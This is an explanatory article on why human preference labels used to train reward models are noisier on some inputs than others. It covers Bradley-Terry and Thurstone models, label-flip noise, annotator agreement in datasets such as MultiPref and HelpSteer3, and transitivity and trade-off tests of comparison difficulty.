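# Input-dependent noise in human preference comparisons: why annotators are more reliable on some inputs, and how reward models can represent it

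## What does it mean for comparison labels to be noisier on some inputs than on others?

A medicinal chemist picks which of two candidate molecules she would rather develop. If both belong to a family she has worked on for years, she will usually pick the better one, and she would pick it again next week. If they come from a branch of chemistry she hardly knows, her pick is closer to a guess, even when one molecule is much better. Her choices contain noise, meaning errors with no fixed direction, and the amount of noise depends on what she is comparing. Statisticians call this input-dependent, or heteroscedastic, noise. Most methods that learn from human choices assume the same amount of noise on every comparison. This assumption also matters for language models, which learn part of their behaviour from choices like hers.

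*Anchor-Based Heteroscedastic Noise for Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Sinaga, Martinelli and Kaski, 2024) uses the chemist as an illustration to motivate a method in which people name in advance some examples they can judge well. Its experiments with real preferences concern sushi and candy, but real chemists have complained of something similar. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung and colleagues (2023) asked chemists at Novartis to choose between molecules in 220 pairs, including 20 repeats that tested whether each chemist agreed with their own earlier choice. Some chemists objected that certain pairs were inherently hard because both compounds contained structures known to be toxic, and the researchers removed those pairs. We can't tell from this objection whether the two compounds were about equally bad, or whether one was clearly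 less bad and the chemists could not tell which.

### From a choice to a trained model

To collect pairwise labels for a language model, developers show annotators two responses to the same prompt and record which one they think is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a data set of human feedback on many models. A user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a current source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records only that choice, so it would be the same whether the annotator follows South African politics or simply liked the longer answer.

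A reward model learns from comparison labels to score responses. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number for a given prompt and response, and train it to score chosen responses higher than rejected ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), this step comes after supervised fine-tuning, in which the language model learns to imitate good responses written by people. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

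Getting from labels to scores requires a formula for how likely a person is to choose one response over another. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. For responses A and B with rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$,

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The difference $r_A - r_B$ is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance that the annotator prefers A, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The reward model is trained to assign the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. The same formula follows if people perceive each response's true reward plus a random error drawn from a fixed bell-like distribution (the Gumbel distribution). Because the spread of that distribution is fixed, the formula assumes equal noise on every input.

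Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparison labels, without a separate reward model. It uses the known solution to the last stage of RLHF. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model, $\pi$ the best model under the penalty and $\tau$ the penalty's strength, then the reward of a response equals $\tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so this term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Developers can therefore put the scaled log-ratios into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the rewards. Because DPO still uses this formula, it still assumes that labels are equally noisy on all inputs.

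### An older formula with unequal noise

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had a more general model a quarter of a century before Bradley and Terry published theirs. In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that people do not judge the same pair the same way every time. The excellence a judge sees in a handwriting specimen fluctuates from one look to the next. Thurstone described the fluctuation with a normal distribution around the specimen's scale value, and he gave each specimen its own standard deviation, which he named its "discriminal dispersion". An ambiguous specimen has a large one. If the fluctuations of the two specimens are independent,

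$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two standard deviations. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, apply this formula to language models, with a mean and a standard deviation for every pair of prompt and response.

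Thurstone's full law has a further term for correlation between the two fluctuations. A judge in a generous mood rates both specimens higher, so the two errors partly cancel and the comparison is less noisy than the separate dispersions suggest. Contrast effects make the comparison noisier, because an unusually good impression of one specimen can lower the judge's impression of the other. So the noise in a comparison can be a property of the pair, and adding up the noise of its two members may misstate it.

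Thurstone listed five cases of his law, each simpler than the last. The formula above is Case III, which sets the correlation to zero. Case V also makes all the dispersions equal. It became the popular version, and *Louis Leon Thurstone in Monte Carlo* describes it as often the basis for analysing paired-comparison experiments. The Bradley-Terry model is similar but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. Thurstone thought Case V might be adequate for rough measurement but warned that its assumption of equal dispersions "should not be made without experimental test". His follow-up paper, *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932), gives a procedure for estimating the dispersions and a criterion for choosing between Case III and Case V.

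### Errors at a fixed gap

Input-dependent noise is the variation in annotators' error rates that remains when the reward gap between the two options is held fixed. Error rates also vary with the gap itself, even when the noise is equal across inputs. In the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the better option 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 95% of the time when it is 3. A data set in which annotators err on nearly half of the labels for some pairs and on a twentieth for others may therefore contain no input-dependent noise, since differences in the gap could explain all of the variation.

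Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) gives an example in which specimens A and B are easy to judge and specimen C is hard. B and C have the same true excellence, and both are better than A. Thurstone estimated that judges would prefer B to A perhaps 90 or 95% of the time, but C to A only 70 or 80% of the time. He also gave a converse example, in which different gaps in excellence produce the same choice rate. B's dispersion is 1.5 times A's, C's is 1.5 times B's, and the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B. Judges then pick the better specimen 71% of the time in both comparisons. In both examples, inferring the gaps from the choice rates alone would give the wrong answer.

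The corresponding case for a language model is a fluent response that misleads in a way that takes work to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, calls comparisons involving such responses "hard because hidden", as opposed to "hard because close". Both kinds pull the choice rate towards 50%, and so do stable differences in taste among annotators, none of whom has made a mistake.

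### Two ways to write the noise

One way is to divide the reward gap by a number that can change from comparison to comparison:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{s}\right).$$

Here $s$ is the noise scale, and setting $s = 1$ everywhere recovers the Bradley-Terry model. (Many papers write the multiplier $\beta = 1/s$ and call it rationality; Xing calls it attention.) At noise scale 4, a gap of 1 produces 56% correct choices, the same as a gap of 0.25 at noise scale 1, because only the ratio of the gap to the noise scale affects the choice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives another example, in which doubling the scale has the same effect as halving every gap, so a pair that people would label correctly 90% of the time is labeled correctly 75% of the time. By Xing's calculation, the number of labels needed to tell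 which of two options is better grows with the square of the noise scale, so a scale of 4 requires about 16 times as many labels as a scale of 1.

Noise can distort the fitted rewards when its scale differs between comparisons. A scale that is uniformly high only shrinks the rewards, which doesn't distort them because the units of reward are arbitrary.

One of the two versions of the formula in Sinaga and colleagues divides each option's value by its own noise level before taking the difference. If two options both have value 2, with noise levels 1 and 4, that version predicts that people choose the less noisy one 82% of the time, even though the values are equal. If both have value −2, the prediction drops to 18%. The prediction therefore depends on where the zero of the value scale is set, which is strange for a model of comparisons. Thurstone's formula avoids this by taking the difference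 first and then dividing it by the noise.

The other way to write the noise leaves the judgment alone and corrupts the record. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe two steps. The annotator first chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, picking a given option with probability $p$. Then, with a flip probability $\varepsilon$ that depends on the example, something reverses the label: a distraction, say, or deliberate tampering. The probability that the label favours that option becomes

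$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

A 20% chance of flipping each label lowers accuracy from 73% to 64%. Accuracy can never exceed 80%, however large the gap between the two options, because a fifth of the labels would be flipped even if every judgment were correct.

| Reward gap | Noise scale 1, no flips | Noise scale 4, no flips | Noise scale 1, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 52% | 54% |
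| 1 | 73% | 56% | 64% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 79% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 95% | 80% |

The larger noise scale lowers accuracy more than the flips do for gaps up to about 5.5, and less beyond that. A large noise scale makes moderate differences hard to detect but has little effect on very large ones, whereas flips cause errors even on easy comparisons. Accuracy on a single pair isn't enough to identify the kind of noise, even if the gap is known, because a noise scale of about 1.76 also lowers accuracy from 73% to 64%. Telling them apart requires measuring accuracy at several gaps to see whether it keeps climbing or levels off.

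Psychophysicists, who study how people perceive physical stimuli, have long separated the same two kinds of error. The slope of an observer's response curve corresponds to the noise scale, and the "lapse rate" is the share of trials on which the observer wasn't paying attention. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* treats a lapse as a guess that is right half the time, so a 20% flip probability has the same effect as a 40% lapse rate.

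A noise scale naturally describes the chemist's errors on unfamiliar molecules, and a flip probability describes a misclick, but many real errors are harder to classify. Xu and colleagues attribute noise mainly to outside disturbances, yet they estimate the flip probability partly from response length, reasoning that long responses strain annotators. That sounds more like difficulty in judging. A model can also combine the two forms. The simulated teachers in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, have both a rationality constant and a fixed chance of flipping. Because neither varies with the input, those teachers still have equal noise in the sense used here.

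### The input and the judge

Noise can also vary because some annotators are more careful than others, and a model can give each annotator their own noise scale. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, make the multiplier on the reward gap a function of the annotator's background, such as age. Equal noise is the special case where the multiplier is always 1, and the multiplier can be negative for annotators who tend to pick the worse response. But if the function depends only on background, the model treats each annotator as equally reliable on every prompt.

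When noise depends only on the annotator, its effect on the pooled data depends on how developers assign annotators to pairs. If they assign them at random, every pair is equally likely to get a careless annotator, so two pairs with the same gap have the same expected error rate. If they send hard medical prompts to one group and casual chat to another, differences between the groups will look like differences between the prompts.

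The two sources combine when annotators are experts in only some subjects. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three increasingly general models. In the first, all annotators share one noise level. In the second, each annotator has their own. In the third, each annotator has a separate level for every type of question, such as law, mathematics or economics. To see what the third model adds, suppose a lawyer and a mathematician each have noise scale 1 in their own field and 4 in the other's. At a gap of 1, each is right 73% of the time in their own field and 56% in the other. Over an even mix of questions, each person averages 65%, and so does each field when averaged over the two people. A model with only one reliability number per person, or only one per field, would therefore miss the 17-point difference in accuracy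 between giving a question to the expert and giving it to the other person.

Reliability may also vary within a type of question. In *The Expertise Problem* (2022), Daniels-Koch and Freedman define each teacher's reliability as a function of the exact pair being compared. They tested the idea with four simulated teachers and a learning algorithm that controls a walking figure. When the algorithm sent each comparison to the most reliable teacher instead of a random one, the average final reward rose from 259 to 890. However, the algorithm was given the teachers' true reliabilities, which nobody has for real people. Their setup also contains pairs that fall outside every teacher's area of expertise, and choosing a different teacher doesn't make those comparisons reliable.

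## How much does annotators' reliability vary, and what predicts it?

Daniels-Koch and Freedman programmed their teachers, so they knew how reliable each one was. Researchers have to estimate the reliability of human annotators, usually by showing the same pair to several of them and counting how often they agree. Agreement is an imperfect measure of reliability because careful annotators can disagree when their tastes differ, and annotators who miss the same factual mistake can agree.

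### Data sets with several votes per pair

Few preference data sets keep every annotator's vote, as Jha found in *Whose Gold?* (2026). In PRISM, for example, each conversation has one participant, so no two people judge the same pair. Much of what we know comes from three data sets.

Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) defines an expert as someone with a graduate degree in the relevant field. The annotators judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference (*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, 2025). The overall scale has five steps, with a tie in the middle, and about a quarter of the votes are ties.

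In HelpSteer2, three to five people per pair, from a pool of roughly 1,000 US crowdworkers, scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. They never compared responses directly, so the difference between a person's two scores serves as their preference. The original release left out pairs with high disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) put them back in *Diverging Preferences*, bringing the total to about 12,000 pairs.

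HelpSteer3 is the largest, with 40,476 pairs and over 6,400 annotators. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025) required annotators to have relevant degrees for science and technology questions, professional software engineering experience for code, and fluency in the language for non-English prompts. Three to five people rated each pair on a six-point scale, from the first response being "much better" to the second being "much better", with no option for a tie.

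| Data set | Pairs | Votes per pair | Scale | Pairs with opposed votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 2 experts, 2 crowdworkers | 5 steps, with a tie | 39% |
| HelpSteer2 | about 12,000 | 3 to 5 crowdworkers | difference between two 1–5 scores | 24% |
| HelpSteer3 | 40,476 | 3 to 5 specialists or crowdworkers, 3 votes kept | 6 steps, no tie | about 5%, after filtering |

The first two percentages come from Zhang and colleagues, who counted pairs on which annotators disagreed about the better response, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

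The low figure for HelpSteer3 comes mostly from the filter. Wang and colleagues kept the three votes that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three were more than two points apart. If three of five annotators prefer A and two prefer B, the released record shows a unanimous vote for A. The 5% figure is calculated from vote counts in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026), which cover part of the data and imply that 118 of 2,467 pairs still had a two-to-one split.

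### How to read an agreement rate

Even without filtering, the share of pairs with opposed votes depends on how many people vote. If each annotator picks the less popular response 10% of the time, 18% of pairs will get opposed votes with two annotators, 27% with three and 34% with four. MultiPref always has four votes per pair and HelpSteer2 often has fewer, so the difference between 39% and 24% doesn't show that MultiPref's annotators were less reliable.

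Ties also affect how often annotators agree. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict on only 44% of pairs, but they picked opposite winners on just 10%. In most of the remaining cases, one person chose a winner and the other called it a tie.

Many papers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}.$$

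A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The weighted version used here penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so "much better" against "much worse" counts nine times as much as "slightly better" against "slightly worse". Weighted kappa is 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2 with the high-disagreement pairs restored. Wang and colleagues report 0.88 for a filtered version of HelpSteer2 and 0.89 for HelpSteer3. Part of the increase may come from asking annotators for a direct comparison instead of two scores, but filtering out disagreement is also bound to raise kappa.

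Correlation between annotators is also easy to misread. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) describes three annotators whose ratings correlated at about 0.17, which its authors first called low but positive agreement. A coefficient that also counts differences in generosity as disagreement was 0.014, almost exactly chance level. That coefficient may understate agreement on comparisons, since a generous annotator scores both responses generously.

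A model can match human labels more often than two people agree with each other, though agreement is often mistaken for the limit on a model's accuracy. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had at least three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. They call this a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels, but it is closer to the lowest value that the upper bound could take. Suppose an expert picks the more popular report with the same probability $p$ for every pair. Two experts then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so 71.4% agreement requires a $p$ of about 83%. A model that always picked the more popular report would match the majority of three experts about 92% of the time. The upper bound would be as low as 71.4%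 only if experts always agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest. The agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show how uncertainty varies between pairs, which is what we need to know to measure input-dependent noise.

In *ReFigBench* (2026), where people compared reconstructions of scientific figures, an automated judge agreed with individual annotators more often than annotators agreed with each other. The judge matched 72.4% of individual human choices, excluding human ties, while independent annotators agreed on 59.1% of 154 shared pairs.

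### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues read 100 disagreements from each data set and grouped their possible causes into ten categories. Three of them then independently coded 50 new disagreements from each data set, and could assign several causes to each one. Their agreement on the exact set of causes was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
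| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: one response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

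The columns add up to more than 100% because some disagreements have more than one cause, and with samples this small the larger shares could easily be off by ten percentage points. Length was the most common cause in both data sets. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and got 356 words from one model and 53 from another. For the underspecified prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described itself as a server, while the other acted like one by printing a command prompt. The refusal categories depend heavily on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why disagreements over safety and over two kinds of refusal appear there and not in HelpSteer2.

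Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from people's individual preferences and not from annotators' errors. The role they give to preferences is plausible, since people are unlikely to all want the same length of answer, but their coding doesn't support the claim about annotators' errors. The coders could see how two responses differed, but had no evidence of why an annotator chose one of them. The "errors" row covers mistakes made by the language model, such as invented facts, and no category covers annotators who were tired or confused. If an annotator gave up halfway through the 356 words and guessed, the coders would record a disagreement about length.

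### Subject

In the research reports, agreement was highest on law (kappa 0.50) and on science and technology (0.48), and lowest on daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35). Lv and colleagues attribute this to how verifiable the subject is. The difference in raw agreement is modest. With two options and a chance rate of 50%, these kappas correspond to about 75% agreement on law and 67% on the arts.

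The spread is similar among scientists. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected researchers' votes on pairs of answers to questions about scientific literature. The 102 researchers in the first phase each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. For 100 pairs in each discipline, a second expert with a closely matching background also judged the answers. The two experts agreed on 87% of pairs in healthcare, 82% in both natural science and engineering, and 78% in the humanities and social sciences. With 100 pairs per discipline, only the difference between the highest and lowest rates approaches statistical significance.

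HelpSteer3 is the only one of these collections that reports code and other languages separately. Weighted kappa is 0.90 for general prompts, 0.89 for science and technology, 0.90 for code and 0.86 for languages other than English. The lower figure for languages need not mean that those annotators were noisier. They worked for a different vendor, and their ratings clustered more around the middle of the scale, which lowers kappa even if annotators differ by the same amount. A rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that two annotators typically differed by about as much on other languages as on general prompts.

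None of these breakdowns controls for the reward gap between the two reports, so agreement may be lower on the arts only because those reports were closer in quality. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each query, which makes the gaps small across topics but not necessarily equal.

The evidence is mixed on whether annotators are more reliable when two responses differ more in quality. In *ReFigBench*, the automated judge and the human annotators agreed on 75.3% of comparisons between different system configurations and 65.1% when only the workflow differed, as one would expect if larger gaps are easier to see. Jha grouped MultiPref pairs by the difference in overall quality between the models that wrote them, and found that experts and crowdworkers disagreed at almost the same rate throughout: 48% for closely matched models and 51% for widely separated ones. But a strong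 model can write a weak response, so the models' average quality is only a rough measure of the gap within a pair. The calculation also relies on an arbitrary rule to settle the many pairs on which the two experts or the two crowdworkers disagreed with each other.

### Length and complexity

Long responses may be harder to judge. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that when a response is full of factual statements, an annotator can easily miss a single false one and judge by writing style instead. The same could happen with code in an unfamiliar language. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper argues for it without measuring an error rate.

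The available comparisons don't show a simple effect of length. Code responses in HelpSteer3 are the longest, at 2,101 characters on average, and have the highest kappa. Non-English responses are the shortest, at 1,157 characters, and have the lowest kappa. However, the code annotators also had professional experience, and the filter may have removed the long pairs on which people disagreed. A fair test would vary length while holding the annotators, subject and quality gap constant.

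### Expertise

One of MultiPref's stated key assumptions is that annotators within a group do not vary, but Jha shows that they do. The two experts on a pair gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time, although some of these disagreements will be between a preference and a tie, since the data contain many ties.

Experts also disagree with crowdworkers. To avoid tie-breaking rules, Jha looked only at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. These pairs looked easy to each group, so disagreement is probably more common across all of MultiPref. Yet ranking the six models by either group's votes gave the same order. A stable model ranking is therefore poor evidence that the labels on individual pairs, which reward models train on, are reliable.

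The 9.2% is the crowdworkers' error rate only if the experts were right every time, and experts may simply value different things, such as precision over readability. In MT-Bench, another set of human judgments of model responses, both groups had expertise, yet the benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited still named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 pairs.

### Strength of preference

Annotators who call one response "much better" ought to be more reliable than those who call it "slightly better". Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3 by holding back one annotator's vote wherever the others all favoured the same response. The held-back annotator agreed with the others 96% of the time when the others' average preference strength was at most 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 3, and in all 3,929 cases when it was higher.

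The perfect score is an artefact of the filter. The filter allows votes two points apart, such as "slightly better" in opposite directions (−1 and +1), but removes pairs with votes three points apart, such as −1 and +2. The only opposed votes that could survive in HelpSteer3 are therefore between people who each had a slight preference, so the test could hardly have come out differently. The unfiltered data fit the pattern less neatly, since they include pairs with strong preferences on both sides.

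### The same person twice

Asking the same person again removes differences in taste between people. Zhao and colleagues had researchers judge pairs a second time after at least two weeks. The researchers repeated their earlier choice 94% of the time, but two different researchers agreed only 82% of the time. If random error were the only reason for disagreement, these rates would be about the same. The 12-point gap must therefore come from stable differences between individuals, either in taste or in what they know and overlook. Researchers in the humanities and social sciences agreed least with each other (78%) and most with themselves (96%), as stable differences would produce, though with 100 pairs this could be chance.

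Self-consistency can be much lower. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called that response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. This difference is in the expected direction, and the comparisons were not filtered by disagreement between annotators, but with 46 strong and 29 slight preferences it could easily be due to chance. A switch to "about the same" also counted as a change, so not all of the remaining 32% were reversals.

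The reason one group scored 94% and the other 68% is unclear. The researchers had training and may have had firmer grounds for their choices, while annotators in the second study compared two answers from the same model. Whatever the reason, repeat error can differ greatly between kinds of task, and a single noise scale fitted to both studies would be wrong for at least one.

Older work also shows that raters can be self-consistent without agreeing with each other. In *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024), raters with detailed written guidelines were 90.5% self-consistent in pairwise comparisons, but they unanimously agreed on only half of the samples.

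Repeat labelling can make annotators look more reliable than they are, because they may remember their first answer. It also fails to detect consistent mistakes, since somebody who doesn't know that a claim is false will miss it both times.

### Checks against a known answer

To detect errors of that kind, researchers need pairs for which they already know the answer. The simplest are attention checks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and some pairs were identical. Annotators gave identical pairs the maximum score in 46 of 48 judgments and never scored them below 4 out of 5. Anyone paying attention should find identical texts easy to compare, so these checks measure the lapse rate almost directly, but they provide little information about errors on difficult pairs.

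Harder checks usually compare annotators' judgments with those of better-qualified people instead of a known answer. In *Play Favorites* (2025), annotators scored single responses on several qualities. Their labels matched those of a more experienced team 91% of the time on average, and at least 84% of the time for each quality. All three annotators agreed on 81% of the scores. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 150 votes cast on their platform by members of the public research community. They could not judge 17 of them because they didn't know the subject. Of the other 133, they considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% defensible and 9% wrong. The 9% therefore leaves out the comparisons that were hardest for the reviewers, and perhaps for the voters too.

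The evidence on whether annotators make more errors as responses become more persuasive is indirect. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to check whether each citation in a response supported its claim, then added citation counts to a Bradley-Terry model to see how each kind affected votes. Among the researchers, supporting citations made a response more likely to win (coefficient 0.155), and irrelevant or contradicting ones made it less likely to win (−0.154). On Search Arena, a platform for general users, irrelevant citations helped a response almost as much as supporting ones (published coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Length also had a smaller effect on the researchers than on general users (0.14 against 0.33).

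The two platforms differ in their questions and models as well as their users, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. But counting agreement would mislead in the Search Arena case. If most users reward a citation that doesn't support its claim, they will agree on the wrong response, and adding more of their votes will only make the label look more certain.

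## When labels split evenly, are the options close, hard to compare, or matters of taste?

Suppose 100 annotators compare two responses and 50 choose each one. The responses may be equally good, so everybody picks at random, and it makes no difference which one a language model learns to give. One may be much better in a way that is hard to judge, so everybody picks almost at random even though the reward gap is large. Or tastes may differ, with half the annotators reliably preferring one response and half the other, so there is no single better response to find.

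Votes from another 100 annotators wouldn't distinguish the three explanations, since all of them predict another roughly even split. Psychologists and economists have therefore compared choices on one pair with choices on related pairs.

### Adding a third option

Suppose people choose A over B, and B over C, more than half the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so people should choose A over C more often than they choose either A over B or B over C. Choice theorists call this requirement strong stochastic transitivity, and it has two weaker versions. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, illustrates all three with people who choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time.

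| Condition | How often people must choose A over C | In the example | Matching class of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | At least half the time | 50% or more | Weak utility |
| Moderate transitivity | More than the smaller of the two rates, unless all three are equal | Over 60% | Moderate utility |
| Strong transitivity | More than the larger of the two rates | Over 80% | Simple scalability |

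Under simple scalability, how often annotators choose the first option over the second depends only on the values of the two options. It increases with the first option's value and decreases with the second's. The Bradley-Terry model and Thurstone's Case V both satisfy simple scalability.

Moderate utility models add a measure of how hard the two options are to compare:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = F\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{d(A,B)}\right).$$

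Here $F$ is an increasing function that gives 50% when the gap is zero, and $d(A,B)$ is a distance between the options that acts as the noise scale. Because it is a distance, it satisfies the triangle inequality, $d(A,C) \le d(A,B) + d(B,C)$, so A and C can't be extremely hard to compare if both are easy to compare with B. Thurstone's law with unequal dispersions has this form, with the standard deviation of the difference between the two perceived values as the distance. Weak utility models use the same formula without the triangle inequality, so the noise scale can be fitted separately for each pair.

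He and Natenzon proved that moderate transitivity is the only testable implication of the moderate utility formula. A set of choice rates for finitely many options fits the formula if it is moderately transitive, and otherwise it doesn't. One half of the proof is short. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, while the distance between A and C is at most the sum of the other two distances. The ratio of gap to distance for A and C is therefore at least

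$$\frac{(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C)}{d(A,B) + d(B,C)},$$

which lies between the ratios for the other two pairs, so it can't be lower than both. For the other half, He and Natenzon construct values and distances that reproduce any moderately transitive set of choice rates.

Transitivity tests can't detect differences in noise that depend only on the prompt. All responses to a given prompt then share the same noise scale, and dividing every gap by the same number doesn't change which choice rates are higher, so strong transitivity still holds among those responses. Violations can reveal only noise that differs between pairs of responses to the same prompt.

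### Trade-offs and dominated options

An example from the statistician L. J. Savage shows why strong transitivity often fails. A child can't choose between a bicycle and a pony. The child is then offered a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child would immediately pick it over the first bicycle, but still can't choose between it and the pony. Strong transitivity would require the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony at least as reliably as over the plain bicycle. Moderate transitivity requires only that the child choose it over the pony more than half the time.

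In 1969 Tversky and Russo found the same pattern in judgments with a right answer. They asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. The inmates correctly picked one rectangle 85% of the time over a smaller one of similar shape, but only 67% of the time over a smaller one of a different shape. The two smaller rectangles had equal areas, so the difference in area was the same in both comparisons.

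The bell adds little value, yet the choice between the two bicycles is nearly certain. The plain bicycle is a dominated option, worse in some respect and better in none, so the child has nothing to weigh against the bell. In an experiment described by He and Natenzon, researchers adjusted two lotteries until each of 21 students was roughly indifferent between them. They then offered a third lottery, which one of the two dominated. Students chose this third lottery 4% of the time over the one that dominated it, but 33% of the time over the other.

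Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, turn this idea into a formula. They assume that an option's value is the sum of its features $a_k$, each multiplied by a weight $\beta_k$. The ease of comparing A and B then increases with

$$\frac{|r_A - r_B|}{\sum_k |\beta_k (a_k - b_k)|}.$$

The denominator adds up all the differences between the options, whichever option they favour. The numerator is what remains after advantages and disadvantages cancel. If one option dominates the other, nothing cancels and the ratio is 1, however small the gap. This explains why people easily reject a dominated option even when it is only slightly worse.

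Phone plans from an earlier version of the paper, *Similarity and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024), show how much the ratio can vary at a fixed gap. A customer who uses 12 gigabytes a month can choose among three plans:

| Plan | Monthly fee (dollars) | Price per gigabyte (dollars) | Total cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 11.00 | 3.35 | 51.20 |
| Q | 32.00 | 1.60 | 51.20 |
| R | 10.50 | 4.45 | 63.90 |

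P and Q each save 12.70 dollars compared with R. P's monthly fee is 50 cents higher than R's and its data charges are 13.20 dollars lower, so the ratio is 12.70/13.70, or 0.93. Q's monthly fee is 21.50 dollars higher than R's and its data charges are 34.20 dollars lower, so the ratio is 12.70/55.70, or 0.23. Shubatt and Yang's model therefore predicts that people will make more mistakes when comparing Q with R than when comparing P with R.

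To test the model, the researchers paid participants to choose plans for a fictional customer whose data use was known. Each question had a cheapest plan, so they knew the true gap and could count errors. They ran a similar experiment on payments at different dates, and the two experiments together produced more than 66,000 decisions. They also analysed over a million existing choices between lotteries. Participants saw some questions twice, which showed how often they changed their answers.

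| Choice between | Changed answers, lightest trade-offs | Changed answers, heaviest trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Phone plans | about 5% | over 20% |
| Payments at different dates | about 5% | about 20% |
| Lotteries | 16% | nearly 30% |

Small gaps don't explain the phone-plan result, which was unchanged when Shubatt and Yang controlled for the difference in cost. For lotteries and delayed payments, they had to estimate the gaps from people's choices, but controlling for those estimates changed the results little. Differences in taste don't explain the results either, because the researchers compared each participant's answer with their own earlier answer and assigned the questions at random.

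The error rate in the phone-plan experiment rose from 5% for the lightest trade-offs to more than 30% for the heaviest. Someone who errs at random 30% of the time would change their answer on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of repeated questions, well above the observed rate. Many participants probably made the same mistake twice, either because they remembered their first answer or because they used the same faulty shortcut, such as looking only at the monthly fee.

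The formula is harder to apply to a chatbot's responses, which don't come with a list of features and agreed weights. It also treats all dominated options as equally easy to reject, although Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that dominance can be more or less obvious. If two responses are identical except that one contains a false date, that one is dominated, but an annotator who doesn't know the correct date can't tell which is better. This is a case of Xing's "hard because hidden".

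### How differences in taste can look like difficulty

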